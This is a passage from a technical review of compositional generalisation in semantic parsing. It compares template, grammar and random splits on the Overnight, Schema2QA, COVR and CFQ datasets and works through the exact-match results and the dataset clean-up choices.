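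```
reference:  type.housingUnit ⊓ postingDate.(January 2) ⊓ size.800
predicted:  type.housingUnit ⊓ size.800 ⊓ postingDate.(January 2)
```

Sorting makes the two identical. The researchers found no errors of this kind with generated wording, where the grammar produces the sentence and the program together. Without the correction, the fault would have made human wording look harder than it is. The researchers left some rarer scoring faults uncorrected, which may still account for a small part of the difference between the two wordings.

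### Two wordings and two splits

The four T5 and BART models score 32 to 35 points lower on new templates in human wording than in generated wording. Measuring how much new templates lower the scores within each wording also requires the random-split scores, which Bogin and colleagues say are high but give no figures for.

Gupta and colleagues published only curves for Overnight, as they did for ATIS. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* has numbers for GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. With one method of choosing the eight solved examples in its prompt, the model scored 43.2% on a random split and 4.9% on a template split. The drop is large, but it doesn't show how much a model trained on the whole training set would lose.

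A closer match exists for the BERT model. Xu, Semnani and colleagues (2020), in *AutoQA*, trained a network of the same general design on Overnight's human paraphrases and tested it on the standard random split. Its exact match was 61.6%. This fills three of the four cells:

| BERT with an LSTM decoder, exact match (%) | Random split | Template split |
|---|---|---|
| Generated wording | unknown | 50.8 |
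| Human wording | 61.6 | 20.5 |

With human wording, the score is about 41 points lower on new templates than on familiar ones. On new templates, it is about 30 points lower for human wording than for generated wording. Calculating the drop on new templates in generated wording would also require a score for generated wording on familiar templates, which is missing. Xu and colleagues remark that a parser trained on generated sentences is nearly perfect on such sentences, but they give no figure for Overnight. Anyone measuring this score would first have to remove duplicates, because each program has only one canonical utterance, and a dataset that repeats it for every paraphrase would put identical pairs in the training and test sets.

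The missing score is also needed to tell whether the two difficulties simply add up. They would if it were 91.9%, because new templates would then lower the score by 41 points in either wording. The combined loss would be smaller than the sum of the separate losses if the missing score were higher, and larger if it were lower. The available results are therefore not enough to divide the total loss into parts for wording, composition and the two together.

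The relative gap, the share of its random-split score that a parser loses on new templates, does allow one conclusion. If g is the missing score, which cannot exceed 100, then:

```
human wording:      1 − 20.5 / 61.6 = 67%
generated wording:  1 − 50.8 / g    = 49% at most
```

The parser lost a larger share of its accuracy on new templates when people worded the requests, whatever the missing score is. This assumes that the experiments are comparable, which is only roughly true, since Xu and colleagues used eight domains and Bogin and colleagues used ten. If reordered conditions counted as errors in the 61.6%, correcting for this would raise that score and widen the gap for human wording.

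Most published results on Overnight are answer accuracies, which are not comparable with exact-match scores. The network that scored 61.6% by exact match returned the right answer for 75.0% of the requests, and in the restaurant domain the two figures were 55.4% and 82.8%. Some of the programs that failed exact match were equivalent to the reference, and others may have returned the right answer by luck, since Overnight's databases contain very few entities. Xu and colleagues list other parsers with answer accuracies of around 80%. In "Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers", GPT-3 reached between 62% and 89%, depending on the domain, with 200 training examples. Comparing these figures with BART-Large's 28.2% would greatly exaggerate the drop in accuracy caused by new templates.

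### New structures bring new phrases

A parser can fail on unfamiliar wording even when the program's structure is not new. Xu and colleagues also trained their network only on generated sentences and tested it on human paraphrases of sentences from the same grammar. Exact match was 27.9%, less than half the network's score after training on human paraphrases.

A template split can have a similar effect, because people often compress a combination of parts into a single phrase. In Wang and colleagues' example, "parent of alice whose gender is female" becomes "mother of alice". A parser trained on generated wording can learn "parent of" and "whose gender is" from other requests. With human wording, holding out this combination may also remove every request with the word "mother" from the training set, so the parser has to guess what the word means as well as build a new program.

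Wang and colleagues tested a related idea on the calendar domain. They grouped the requests by how many noun phrases the grammar had embedded inside the main one, and varied which groups they used for training. The scores are answer accuracy on human paraphrases:

| Embedded noun phrases in training | Embedded noun phrases in test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 22.9 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 85.8 |
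| 0 or 1 | 2 | 28.1 |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 47.5 |

Leaving the tested depth out of training lowered the score by 63 points at one embedded phrase but only 19 at two. The reported explanation is that one embedded phrase is where people begin to use compressed wording, such as "articles that came after X" for "article whose publication date is larger than publication date of X". A parser that has learned such phrases can reuse them in deeper requests.

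The loss is smaller partly because accuracy started lower, at only 47.5% for two embedded phrases even with full training. The relative losses are 73% and 41%, which still fits the explanation. But without training on requests that deep, the parser got only 28.1% of them right, so knowing the shorter phrases was far from enough.

### Paraphrases are not what users ask

Overnight's human wording also differs from the wording of real users, because the workers had a canonical utterance in front of them. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, measured the consequences. They repeated the Overnight procedure for GeoQuery and Scholar, two datasets that already had real questions to compare with. One of their examples shows how closely workers stick to the original:

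| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Grammar | river that traverses california and that has the largest length |
| Crowd worker | What river that traverses California has the largest length? |
| Real question | What is the longest river in California? |

The programs differ too. About 55% of the examples from the grammar involved negation, compared with 1% of the real questions. The grammar also generated requests that nobody would make, such as one for the sum of the publication years of all papers on semantic parsing. The researchers judged 31 of 100 sampled geography requests to be unlikely.

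To separate the effect of wording from that of the programs, Herzig and Berant took the programs of the real questions and generated a canonical utterance for each. Twelve graduate students then paraphrased these utterances, with instructions to move well away from the original wording. The researchers trained the same parser on three kinds of data and tested it on real questions, scoring its answers:

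| Training data | GeoQuery (%) | Scholar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 86.3 | 83.4 |
| Paraphrases, programs from the real questions | 77.7 | 73.5 |
| Paraphrases, programs from the grammar | 61.9 | 40.8 |

Paraphrased wording alone lowered scores by about 9 points on average, even with careful paraphrasers. Using the grammar's programs as well lowered them by about 24 more. Some of those 24 points may also be due to wording, because crowd workers rather than students wrote the last set of paraphrases.

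Much of the loss came from templates missing from the training data. The grammar's programs covered the templates of 76.5% of the real GeoQuery questions and 63.7% of the Scholar ones. On GeoQuery, the parser answered 78.7% of the covered questions correctly but only 10.7% of the others. On Scholar, the figures were 65.6% and 5.2%. The grammar had generated nearly everything up to a fixed depth, so most of the missing templates must have been deeper, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy. One more level of depth would have covered 89.4% of the GeoQuery questions but raised the number of utterances to paraphrase from 4,480 to about 250,000.

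Herzig and Berant did not test Overnight's own domains, but Wang and colleagues had run a small check of this kind on the calendar domain. They asked workers to write their own questions, and the grammar could express about half of them. Their parser answered 46.3% of these correctly, compared with 74.4% of the paraphrases in the ordinary test set. Xu and colleagues object that testing on paraphrases favours parsers trained on paraphrases. The scores for human wording on Overnight are therefore probably higher than the same parsers would get on real questions.

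Herzig and Berant instead start with real questions. An algorithm picks the five canonical utterances that seem closest to a question, and a worker chooses the one with the same meaning, if there is one. The grammar supplies the program for the chosen utterance. Parsers trained on this data averaged 70.6% on the real test questions, compared with 51.3% for the Overnight procedure.

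## Schema2QA: cleaning a generated dataset until only composition is hard

Overnight's grammar produces one stilted sentence per program, and crowd workers add the variety. Schema2QA, a toolkit for building question-answering systems from website data, generates much of that variety automatically. Some of the generated sentences are so unclear that no parser could translate them reliably. Researchers who wanted to study composition had to repair these sentences first, which changed the task.

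### From a web schema to questions

Many websites label their content with Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that helps search engines identify details such as a restaurant's cuisine or a person's employer. *Schema2QA* (Xu, Campagna and colleagues, 2020) converted this vocabulary into database tables for restaurants, people, movies, books and music, with a column for each property, and filled them with data from sites such as Yelp and LinkedIn.

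A developer then writes a few phrases for each column. For `alumniOf`, which holds a person's university, they include "alumni of", "studied at" and "educated at". About 800 general templates, the same for every domain, turn such phrases into questions. Each template works like a rule of a synchronous grammar. With T for a table, F for a column and V for a value, one of the simplest is:

```
T → ⟨ T with F equal to V ,  T filter F == V ⟩
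```

This rule generates "restaurants with cuisine equal to Chinese". Other templates express the same condition as "Chinese restaurants" or "restaurants that serve Chinese food".

The templates run on Genie, a toolkit for virtual assistants (Campagna, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Overnight's generator listed every program up to a fixed depth. Genie has too many functions for that, so it samples programs at random, with fewer examples at greater depths. It also swaps the values in each example for others from long lists, so that a parser cannot simply memorise them. For Schema2QA, it generated 270,081 sentences per domain, and crowd workers paraphrased less than 2% of them.

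Xu and colleagues collected test questions from crowd workers who saw a list of properties and a few sample queries, but none of the training sentences. A parser trained only on Schema2QA's generated sentences got 60.1% of these questions right by exact match, compared with 2.6% when it was trained on sentences from Overnight's templates. Adding the paraphrases to Schema2QA's sentences raised accuracy to 69.7%, ranging from 78.6% on questions with one property to 45.0% on those with three or more.

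### Programs in ThingTalk

Schema2QA's programs are in ThingTalk, a language for virtual assistants. A program can specify when to act, which data to fetch and what to do with it. For "emails from Alice", Campagna and colleagues give:

```
now => (@com.gmail.inbox()) filter sender = "Alice" => notify
```

`now` runs the program once, immediately, and `notify` shows the result to the user. Only the part between them varies for database questions, so researchers often leave out the rest. For "can you find a hotel that accepts dogs?", the shortened program is `(@Hotel) filter petsAllowed:Boolean == true`, where `Boolean` means the column holds true or false.

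The clauses of a ThingTalk query combine much like the phrases of an English question. The language also hides some of the joins that made ATIS's SQL queries so much longer than its questions. Its designers wanted every meaning to have exactly one program, so the language puts operators in a fixed order and sorts conditions alphabetically (Lam, Campagna and colleagues, 2022, *ThingTalk*). This makes the reference programs consistent, although a parser may still write the conditions in another order, as on Overnight.

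Genie's developers ran a compositional test in 2019. They trained a parser using 8,195 paraphrases and an older version of ThingTalk. It scored 95% on paraphrases whose programs resembled those in training, but only 48% on paraphrases that combined functions in new ways. They concluded that the dataset was too small to teach composition and added large numbers of generated sentences to the training data.

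### Millions of generated pairs beside 1,619 human questions

In *Finding needles in a haystack*, Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021) studied whether generated sentences help with new structures in human questions. They collected 2,490 human-worded questions from six Schema2QA domains, the original five plus hotels, and used 1,619 for training. They then generated about 7 million more pairs with AutoQA, a later version of the toolkit in which Xu and colleagues replaced the developer's phrases with automatically generated ones.

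Oren and colleagues made a random split and a template split that share the same training set. Their templates are very coarse because they mask the names of tables, columns, operators and functions as well as values. The researchers chose this because early experiments suggested that masking only values might make the split too easy. As a result, "How many people are there" and "how many hotels are there" have the same template, and so do requests for hotels that allow pets and requests for books in ebook format.

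The human-worded training questions have 33 templates. The compositional test set has 304 questions with 20 other templates. The researchers also removed pairs with those 20 templates from the generated training data, which left 5.8 million pairs with 251 templates.

They trained BART-Base on a sample of the generated pairs and then on the human questions. A purely random sample contains mostly common templates, so they also tried a method that first picks a template and then an example of it. If a template T accounts for a share p(T) of the generated pairs, the method draws it with probability:

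```
p(T)^α / (sum of p(T')^α over all templates T')
```

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, while α = 0 makes every template equally likely. In a pool with two templates, for example, α = 0 would draw half of the sample from a template that makes up 1% of the pool, until its examples ran out.

The table gives exact match in percent and the number of templates in the parser's training data, counted for one sample of each kind.

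| Generated pairs added | Templates seen | Random split | Template split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 81.2 | 20.1 |
| 5,000, random | 77 | 78.9 | 22.2 |
| 1 million, random | 223 | 85.0 | 37.7 |
| 2,000, even across templates | 256 | 80.7 | 27.8 |
| 5,000, even across templates | 258 | 83.4 | 41.4 |
| 120,000, even across templates | 261 | 84.4 | 43.0 |

Without generated data, the parser lost 75% of its random-split score on new templates. A million random pairs reduced this relative gap to 56%, and 5,000 evenly sampled pairs reduced it to 50%. The two samples' scores on the template split differ by only 3.7 points, about as much as scores vary between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that the small sample matched the large one with 0.5% of the data.

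The parser apparently needed both more templates and enough examples of each one. The even samples of 2,000 and 5,000 pairs covered almost the same number of templates, but their scores differed by nearly 14 points.

Oren and colleagues also tried building the sample by repeatedly adding the pair that most increased its variety of small program-tree pieces. With 120,000 pairs, this method reached 40.2% on the template split, slightly less than the even-sampling method.

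The best of these parsers still got more than half of the human questions with new templates wrong. The researchers sorted the errors of eight parsers by hand and found that between 52% and 92% of each parser's errors were what they call linking errors, where the program does not match the information in the question. Some of these programs contained invented names, which suggests trouble matching words to values. Others lacked sorting or filtering steps, which could just as well be a failure of composition. The scores on human questions therefore do not measure how much of the loss comes from new combinations.

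### Cleaning the programs

Bogin and colleagues used only the generated sentences about people. Even so, models at first scored too low on a random split, for reasons unrelated to composition. The researchers do not report those scores but describe the repairs.

They began with the form of the programs. A request for people with at least eight awards originally had this program:

```
now => (@org.schema.Person.Person) filter
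       count(param:award:Array(String)) >= 8 => notify
```

They removed the parts that never matter, shortened the name of the table, and moved `filter` to the front, so that it takes the table and the condition as its arguments:

```
filter (Person) (count(award) >= NUMBER_VAL)
```

The new order makes the program easier to draw as a tree, which the researchers needed for their analysis of local structures.

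`NUMBER_VAL` comes from another repair to the dataset. Genie's long lists of values had put thousands of random names into the data, many of which do not look like names. One sentence describes people as "alumni of seems like some people", where the last four words are supposed to be the name of a university. A parser has to work out where such a name begins and ends before it can translate the rest. The researchers replaced every string in the programs with `STR_VAL` and every number with `NUMBER_VAL`, so the parser no longer had to reproduce the names.

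### "alger lake, mi"

The sentences needed a different treatment because some of them do not indicate which column a value belongs to. For example, the request for people "that have alger lake, mi" has no reference to the `workLocation` column that its program filters.

Such sentences result from trying to sound natural. People leave out the name of a column when the value makes it obvious. "Stanford people", one of AutoQA's examples, is clear to anyone who knows that Stanford is a university. Recognising a place name doesn't help in the same way, since a person can live in one place and work in another. To reduce this risk, AutoQA renames one column `homeLocation` to distinguish it from `workLocation` and drops most phrases that fit two columns of the same type, but the request about Alger Lake still got through.

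If Bogin and colleagues had put `STR_VAL` into the sentence too, the request would have ended in "that have STR_VAL", which is even less informative. They instead replaced each string in the sentence with the name of the column that the program uses for it:

| | End of the request |
|---|---|
| Before | having job title containing animal health technician that have alger lake, mi |
| After | having job title containing jobTitle that have workLocation |

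The second version is odd English, but it lets a parser determine which column to filter. In Schema2QA, the models take the altered sentences as input and output the altered programs, whereas in the other datasets researchers used placeholders only to group examples for a template split.

The replacement also means that the parser no longer has to copy the right name into each condition. The same request mentions two possible employers, and after the clean-up it reads "either worksFor or worksFor", while both employers become `STR_VAL` in the program.

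### Holding out 70% of the templates

For the template split, the researchers also masked column names and comparison operators. The program about awards then has the same template as one that finds people with at most three employers, because both count the entries in a column and compare the result with a number. They did not mask functions such as `count`, so their templates are finer-grained than those of Oren and colleagues.

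This gave 139 templates. The researchers had held out 20% of the templates for ATIS and Overnight, but models scored too high on Schema2QA for a useful analysis, so the researchers held out 70% instead. Each of the five splits has about 42 templates for training and 97 for testing. The training sets average 15,940 examples. The test sets average 832, with at most ten per template.

| Model | Exact match on Schema2QA template splits (%) |
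|---|---|
| BERT with an LSTM decoder | 54.1 |
| BART-Base | 77.9 |
| BART-Large | 82.0 |
| T5-Base | 83.4 |
| T5-Large | 88.0 |

The choice of model matters more here than on the earlier datasets. The best and worst of the four T5 and BART models are 10 points apart, compared with about 3 on both ATIS and Overnight's generated wording.

The scores are also much higher than the roughly 60% that these models reached on Overnight's generated wording, where the training sets had a similar number of templates (44). This difference doesn't show that ThingTalk is easier to compose than Overnight's language. Each Schema2QA template has about 380 training examples, compared with 34 in Overnight, and since column names are masked, these examples can show the same structure with many different columns. The parser also reads those column names in the sentence. The researchers chose the share of held-out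 templates to bring the scores down, so the scores partly reflect that choice.

### How far scores fall after the clean-up

Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022), in *Structurally Diverse Sampling Reduces Spurious Correlations in Semantic Parsing Datasets*, the first version of their study of diverse training sets, fine-tuned BART-Base on small random samples of the cleaned data and tested it on both kinds of split:

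| Training examples | Random split (%) | Template split (%) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 82 |
| 300 | 86.5 | 45.0 | 48 |
| 600 | 91.7 | 63.6 | 31 |

With 600 examples, the model got over 90% of requests right on the random split, so unclear wording and scoring faults can explain only a small part of its errors on new templates. The relative gap between the two splits also shrinks quickly with more training data, and faster still when the sample covers more templates.

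Bogin and colleagues trained the same model on far more examples, and it scored 77.9% on new templates. If it would have scored at least 91.7% on a random split with that much data, new templates lowered its score by about 14 points or more.

On the human-worded questions, BART-Base scored 81.2% on the random split but 20.1% on the template split after training on 1,619 examples. On the cleaned data, training on 1,000 random examples was enough to reach 76.5% on new templates. Scores on the two versions are therefore fairly close on a random split but 56 points apart on a template split. The clean-up cannot explain the whole difference, because the human-worded questions also cover six domains and have coarser templates. However, a gap remains even when only questions about people are compared. The development set for new templates had only 23 of these in human wording, and no sampling method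 averaged more than 16% on them.

### What the clean-up gains and costs

The clean-up makes the drop in scores interpretable. Before it, a parser could fail on either split by choosing the wrong column for "alger lake, mi", an error unrelated to composition. Afterwards, the sentence supplies the columns for its string values, but the parser still has to nest functions correctly, choose the operators and join conditions with "and" or "or". If it fails on a new template after succeeding on familiar ones, the new structure is the most likely reason.

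The drawback is that the parser no longer has to match names to columns, which is a large part of the work in a real system. When Xu and colleagues examined their parser's errors on human questions, they estimated that better recognition of names would remove about half of them. A deployed parser receives "alger lake, mi", not `workLocation`. Another component would have to replace the name first, perhaps by looking up which column contains it, and would pass any mistakes on to the parser. A score of 88.0% on the cleaned data therefore doesn't estimate how often a working assistant would understand a new kind of request.

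The repair also changed sentences that were not faulty. In "job title containing animal health technician", the wording already identifies the column, and a parser could learn to use it. Replacing the value with `jobTitle` removes this solvable matching problem along with the unsolvable one. If the researchers had discarded only the requests that fail to identify a column, the parser would still have had to do the matching that a person can do. However, random-split scores would probably have been lower and the errors harder to attribute to composition.

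## COVR: holding out pairs of grammar rules

COVR, the source of the request about black dogs, takes its sentences from a small grammar that Bogin and colleagues wrote. Unlike Schema2QA's sentences, these needed no repair before the researchers could attribute errors to composition. The researchers also know which rules produced each sentence, so they can use grammar splits.

Two datasets are called COVR. In the 2021 dataset, a model answers questions about photographs, while in the 2022 dataset, which has no images, it translates sentences into programs. Only the 2022 dataset tests semantic parsing, but its grammar imitates the 2021 questions, and the 2021 experiments already held out combinations according to what the programs do.

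### Questions about photographs

*COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from photographs with scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture, their attributes and their relations. Part of a scene graph might describe a man catching a frisbee and wearing jeans. The generator looks for photographs that match this description and distractors that nearly match it, such as a woman catching a frisbee. It then fills in one of 15 question templates, which cover operations such as counting, comparing, and quantifying with "all" or "some". Each question comes with up to five images, an answer and a program.

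The distractors keep a model from answering correctly while ignoring part of the question. If only one man appears in all the images, a model can answer a question about the man catching a frisbee without looking for a frisbee. On a random split, the accuracy of VisualBERT, a pre-trained model for text and images, fell from 67.6% to 56.9% when it was trained with random images in place of the distractors.

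The dataset has 262,069 questions, whose programs reduce to 640 different ones when all nouns, attributes and relations are anonymised. The researchers use these programs only to decide which questions to hold out. VisualBERT picks an answer, such as "true" or "3", rather than outputting a program, so a wrong answer can come from an error in processing either a photograph or the question.

### Splitting by what the program does

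To define a split, Bogin and colleagues use properties, which are yes-or-no facts about a program. One property is that the program contains the quantifier "all". Another is that its quantifier applies to a complex description, meaning one with an attribute or a relation. The training set may contain questions with either property, but questions with both go to the test set:

| Properties | Example | Set |
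|---|---|---|
| "All", simple description | All birds are black | training |
| Another quantifier, complex description | No man that is next to a horse is standing | training |
| "All", complex description | All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black | test |

VisualBERT got 57.7% of these test questions right. That figure means little by itself, because the answer is always true or false and guessing would get about half of them right. Nor is 100% a fair target, since the model makes many mistakes even on familiar kinds of question. The researchers therefore calculate a generalisation score:

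```
generalisation score = (zero-shot − text-only) / (size-matched − text-only)
```

"Zero-shot" is the accuracy of the model trained without the held-out combination. "Text-only" is the accuracy of a model that receives the question with the images blanked out. "Size-matched" is the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample of the full training set, about as large as the zero-shot model's training set. This control is needed because holding out the combination removed 12,900 training questions, and the smaller training set might explain some of the loss.

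For "all" with a complex description, the calculation is:

```
(57.7 − 50.8) / (77.3 − 50.8) = 6.9 / 26.5 = 26%
```

The model thus gained about a quarter of what it could have gained from the images if its training had included such questions. The table gives the results of all ten zero-shot tests, with generalisation scores calculated from the published accuracies. ViLBERT is a second model with the same number of parameters and the same pre-training data as the first.

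| Held out of training | Text-only | Zero-shot | Size-matched | Score, VisualBERT (%) | Score, ViLBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All" with a complex description | 50.8 | 57.7 | 77.3 | 26 | 54 |
| Counting with an attribute ("There are 3 black dogs") | 41.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 82 | 77 |
| Counting with several relations | 40.5 | 74.1 | 82.2 | 81 | 76 |
| Asking whether things share a colour | 49.8 | 66.0 | 71.2 | 76 | 84 |
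| Template: "Do all dogs have the same color?" | 50.4 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 78 | 42 |
| Template: "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?" | 49.6 | 0.0 | 75.4 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Template: "The man is carrying a X or Y?" | 52.0 | 1.6 | 62.6 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Both templates that check a stated number | 49.8 | 41.7 | 77.6 | below 0 | below 0 |
| Random 20% of anonymised programs | 43.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 32 | 30 |
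| Random pairs of names (lexical split) | 47.5 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 93 | 95 |

### Held-out templates and held-out word pairs

VisualBERT scored below the text-only model on three of the four tests with held-out question templates. It scored 0.0% on the pink towel questions, although a model that always answered "true" would get about half of them right, so it must have given a different kind of answer. It may have answered with a colour, because the training set still had questions such as "Is the table that is under donuts dark or tan?" The text-only model did not have this problem because it was trained on the full dataset, including the held-out templates. These failures may therefore have less to do with combining operations than with recognising what kind of answer a question requires.

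For the lexical split, the researchers picked 65 pairs of names at random and kept each pair from occurring together in training, although every name occurred at least 50 times. Both models handled the new pairs nearly as well as familiar ones. They did much worse when the researchers held out a random 20% of the anonymised programs, which is equivalent to a template split. Zheng and Lapata's parser had likewise improved on new words in known structures but not on new structures.

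Bogin and colleagues suggest that large or complex pieces are harder to combine than small ones. Counting does not fit this well, since counting objects with several relations is a fairly complex combination, yet both models scored above 75% on it. Results in the middle of the table also vary between the two models. Their scores differ by 28 points in the first row and by 36 in the row about dogs of the same colour.

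In eleven further tests, the researchers left 250 examples of the tested property in training instead of removing them all. When those 250 were the only questions with any comparative, VisualBERT's generalisation score was 14%. When only questions with "more" were that rare, it was 95%, presumably because the model could learn from "less" and "same number". ViLBERT showed the same pattern (44% and 103%). For quantifiers, the pattern held for VisualBERT, which scored 18% when every quantifier was rare and 76% when only "all" was, but not for ViLBERT, which scored 53% and 43%.

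The researchers also tested the models on questions that crowd workers had reworded, and concluded that natural wording makes composition harder. In the tests with 250 examples, VisualBERT's generalisation score fell in eight of eleven cases, for example from 95% to 50% for "more". The zero-shot tests give weaker support. The score for held-out programs fell only from 32% to 31%, and the score for counting with an attribute rose from 82% to 98%.

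### Sentences and programs without images

In the 2022 dataset, a model's answer no longer depends on what it recognises in a photograph. Bogin and colleagues wrote a new grammar that generates only sentences and programs, along with rules that block illogical ones. Its vocabulary is tiny. It has four nouns (dog, cat, mouse and animal), three relations, such as "chasing", and seven colours and shapes. For example, the program for "What is the number of black dog that is chasing mouse?" is:

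```
count(with_relation(filter(black, find(dog)), chasing, find(mouse)))
```

`with_relation` keeps the black dogs that are chasing a mouse, and `count` counts them. The sentence is clumsy, but each content word has a matching symbol in the program. A parser doesn't have to copy long place names or guess columns.

### The grammar-split algorithm

A grammar split needs one or more pairs of rules to hold out. Trying every possible set of pairs would be impractical, since each additional pair doubles the number of sets. Bogin and colleagues therefore use a procedure that generates a manageable number of them:

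1. List the meaningful categories of the grammar, which linguists call non-terminals. A category is meaningful if at least two rules expand it, or if it appears on the right-hand side of at least two rules.
2. Choose two meaningful categories and form every pair that consists of a rule expanding one and a rule expanding the other.
3. Generate candidate sets of pairs to hold out. One candidate contains all the pairs. Each pair also forms a candidate by itself. Finally, each rule gives a candidate containing all the pairs that include it.
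4. For each candidate, put an example in the test set if its derivation uses both rules of any pair in the set. The other examples are available for training.
5. Discard the split if a symbol in the test programs never occurs in the training programs.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other choice of two meaningful categories.

Step 1 avoids pointless pairs. In COVR's grammar, the category `count` has a single rule, which writes the symbol `count`, and only one other rule uses this category. The two rules always occur together, so holding out the pair would remove every use of `count` from training.

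The researchers illustrate the procedure with two categories. `boolean_pair` joins two statements and has one rule for `and` and one for `or`. `boolean_single` produces one statement, and its rules include one for saying that something exists ("there is dog") and one for comparing two counts ("the number of dog is greater than the number of cat"). Pairing each `boolean_pair` rule with each of these two `boolean_single` rules gives four pairs.

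With m rules for one category and n for the other, step 3 generates:

```
1 + m × n + (m + n) candidate sets
```

For m = n = 2, this is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. To see which of them would pass the check in step 5, suppose that these are the only two kinds of statement and that either kind can also stand alone:

| Held out | What `and` and `or` join in training | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All four pairs | neither symbol occurs | fails |
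| `and` + existence | `and` joins only comparisons | passes |
| `and` + comparison | `and` joins only existence statements | passes |
| `or` + existence | `or` joins only comparisons | passes |
| `or` + comparison | `or` joins only existence statements | passes |
| `and` + either kind of statement | `and` does not occur | fails |
| `or` + either kind of statement | `or` does not occur | fails |
| Existence + either `and` or `or` | both join only comparisons | passes |
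| Comparison + either `and` or `or` | both join only existence statements | passes |

The paper's illustration omits the last two of these nine sets, each of which pairs one kind of statement with both `and` and `or`, although the written procedure generates them. The researchers give no reason. The solvability check cannot explain the omission, because in this example both missing sets pass it and three of the seven included sets fail it. The omission is most likely a mistake. The accompanying text also has the wrong number for the set with all four pairs.

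### What the held-out examples look like

In an earlier version of the same paper, Bogin and colleagues show three of the resulting splits, each with a predicted easiness between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the training programs contain combinations similar to the held-out ones.

| Held out | Part of a test sentence | Predicted easiness |
|---|---|---|
| `eq` ("is equal to") with `and` or `or` | "... is equal to black or there is mouse" | 0.09 |
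| `with_relation` with `filter` | "animal that is looking at white animal" | 0.43 |
| `or` with `exists` | "... are square or there is animal ..." | 0.94 |

In the split that holds out the pair `with_relation` and `filter`, the training set still contains the phrases "white cats" and "cats that are looking at animals". It doesn't contain "animals that are looking at white animals", because the program for that phrase needs both rules.

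The two rules need only occur in the same derivation, not next to each other. Consider a sentence that compares the number of white cats with the number of cats chasing a mouse:

```
gt(count(filter(white, find(cat))),
   count(with_relation(find(cat), chasing, find(mouse))))
```

`filter` and `with_relation` are in separate branches here. The example still goes to the test set because its derivation uses both rules. A grammar split thus removes every direct combination of the two rules from training, but its test set can also contain programs that use both rules without combining them directly. Such programs are probably easier and may raise the score on some splits.

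### High averages over 124 splits

The procedure produced 124 valid splits, with an average of 3,000 training examples and 500 test examples each. The training examples cover about 1,510 templates on average, or roughly two examples per template, far fewer than in Overnight or Schema2QA. Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned the same models as before on every split:

| Model | Average exact match on COVR grammar splits (%) |
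|---|---|
| BERT with an LSTM decoder | 70.0 |
| BART-Large | 85.4 |
| BART-Base | 86.3 |
| T5-Large | 87.8 |
| T5-Base | 88.2 |

These averages are about as high as the best result on Schema2QA's template splits, even though the researchers deliberately held out combinations of rules. But an average of 88% over 124 splits could mean either that models get roughly one request in eight wrong on every split, or that they get everything right on 109 splits and everything wrong on the other 15.

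The results seem closer to the second pattern. *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) uses ten COVR grammar splits, called COVR-10. Fine-tuned T5 averaged 21.5% on these ten, compared with T5-Large's 87.8% on all 124.

If the ten come from the same 124 and the scores are comparable, a short calculation gives T5-Large's average on the others:

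```
(124 × 87.8 − 10 × 21.5) / 114 = 93.6%
```

The ten splits would then account for about half of the model's errors, although they contain only 8% of the test examples. The model would do well on most of the remaining splits. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would not learn that the model fails almost completely on some combinations of familiar rules. In the hard splits, the training set tends to contain nothing similar to the held-out combination.

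COVR-10 is still used as a difficult test. For example, Long, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* to compare ways of choosing the solved examples in a language model's prompt.

### Why random template splits miss these combinations

Bogin and colleagues also made five random template splits of COVR, each holding out 30% of the templates. The four T5 and BART models averaged 94.6% on them, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. That is nearly the largest spread possible for 20 scores with such a high average, so one score must have been close to zero and the other 19 must have averaged above 99%.

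The grammar splits are harder on average because a random choice of templates rarely removes a whole combination from training. Suppose that `exists` occurs under `or` in only ten templates. In a split that holds out 20% of templates at random, all ten would have to land in the test set for the combination to disappear from training:

```
0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001
```

This would happen about once in ten million splits. Most combinations in COVR occur in many more than ten templates, since the test set of a grammar split has 372 templates on average. In a random template split, each test program has a new template, but the pairs of neighbouring symbols in it usually still appear in the training set.

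COVR's anonymisation makes some targeted tests impossible even with perfect luck. It replaces `and` and `or` with the same placeholder, so these two programs have one template and always stay on the same side of a template split:

```
and(exists(find(dog)), exists(find(cat)))
or(exists(find(dog)), exists(find(cat)))
```

A template split therefore cannot put the `and` program in the test set while leaving its `or` counterpart in training, but a grammar split can, because it uses the original rules and ignores templates. The same template may then appear in both sets. A model might get the `and` program right by changing one symbol in the `or` program, which makes such a split easier than you would expect from its held-out rules alone.

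## CFQ: choosing the split by measured divergence

A grammar split holds out a few chosen pairs of rules. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) looked at all combinations of rules at once. They defined a measure of how much the combinations in the test set differ from those in training, then searched for splits that maximize it. They built the CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) dataset for this purpose.

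### How CFQ generates a question

Most CFQ questions are about films and the people who make them, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" Each question comes with a query in SPARQL, a language for databases that store facts as a subject, a relation and an object. The database is Freebase, a large public collection of such facts. For the models, the researchers replace names with placeholders such as M0 in both the question and the query. With shortened relation names, the query for "Who directed M0?" is:

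```
SELECT DISTINCT ?x0 WHERE {
  ?x0 a person .
  ?x0 director.film M0
}
```

It returns every `?x0` that is a person and directed M0. The generator has 443 rules of four types:

| Type | Rules | What they do | Example from "Who directed M0?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 211 | Build the question together with a logical form | Pair "directed" with the concept of directing a film |
| Inference | 17 | Rewrite the logical form | Turn "did some directing, and M0 was the film" into "is the director of M0" |
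| Resolution | 21 | Translate the logical form into SPARQL | Write the condition `?x0 a person` |
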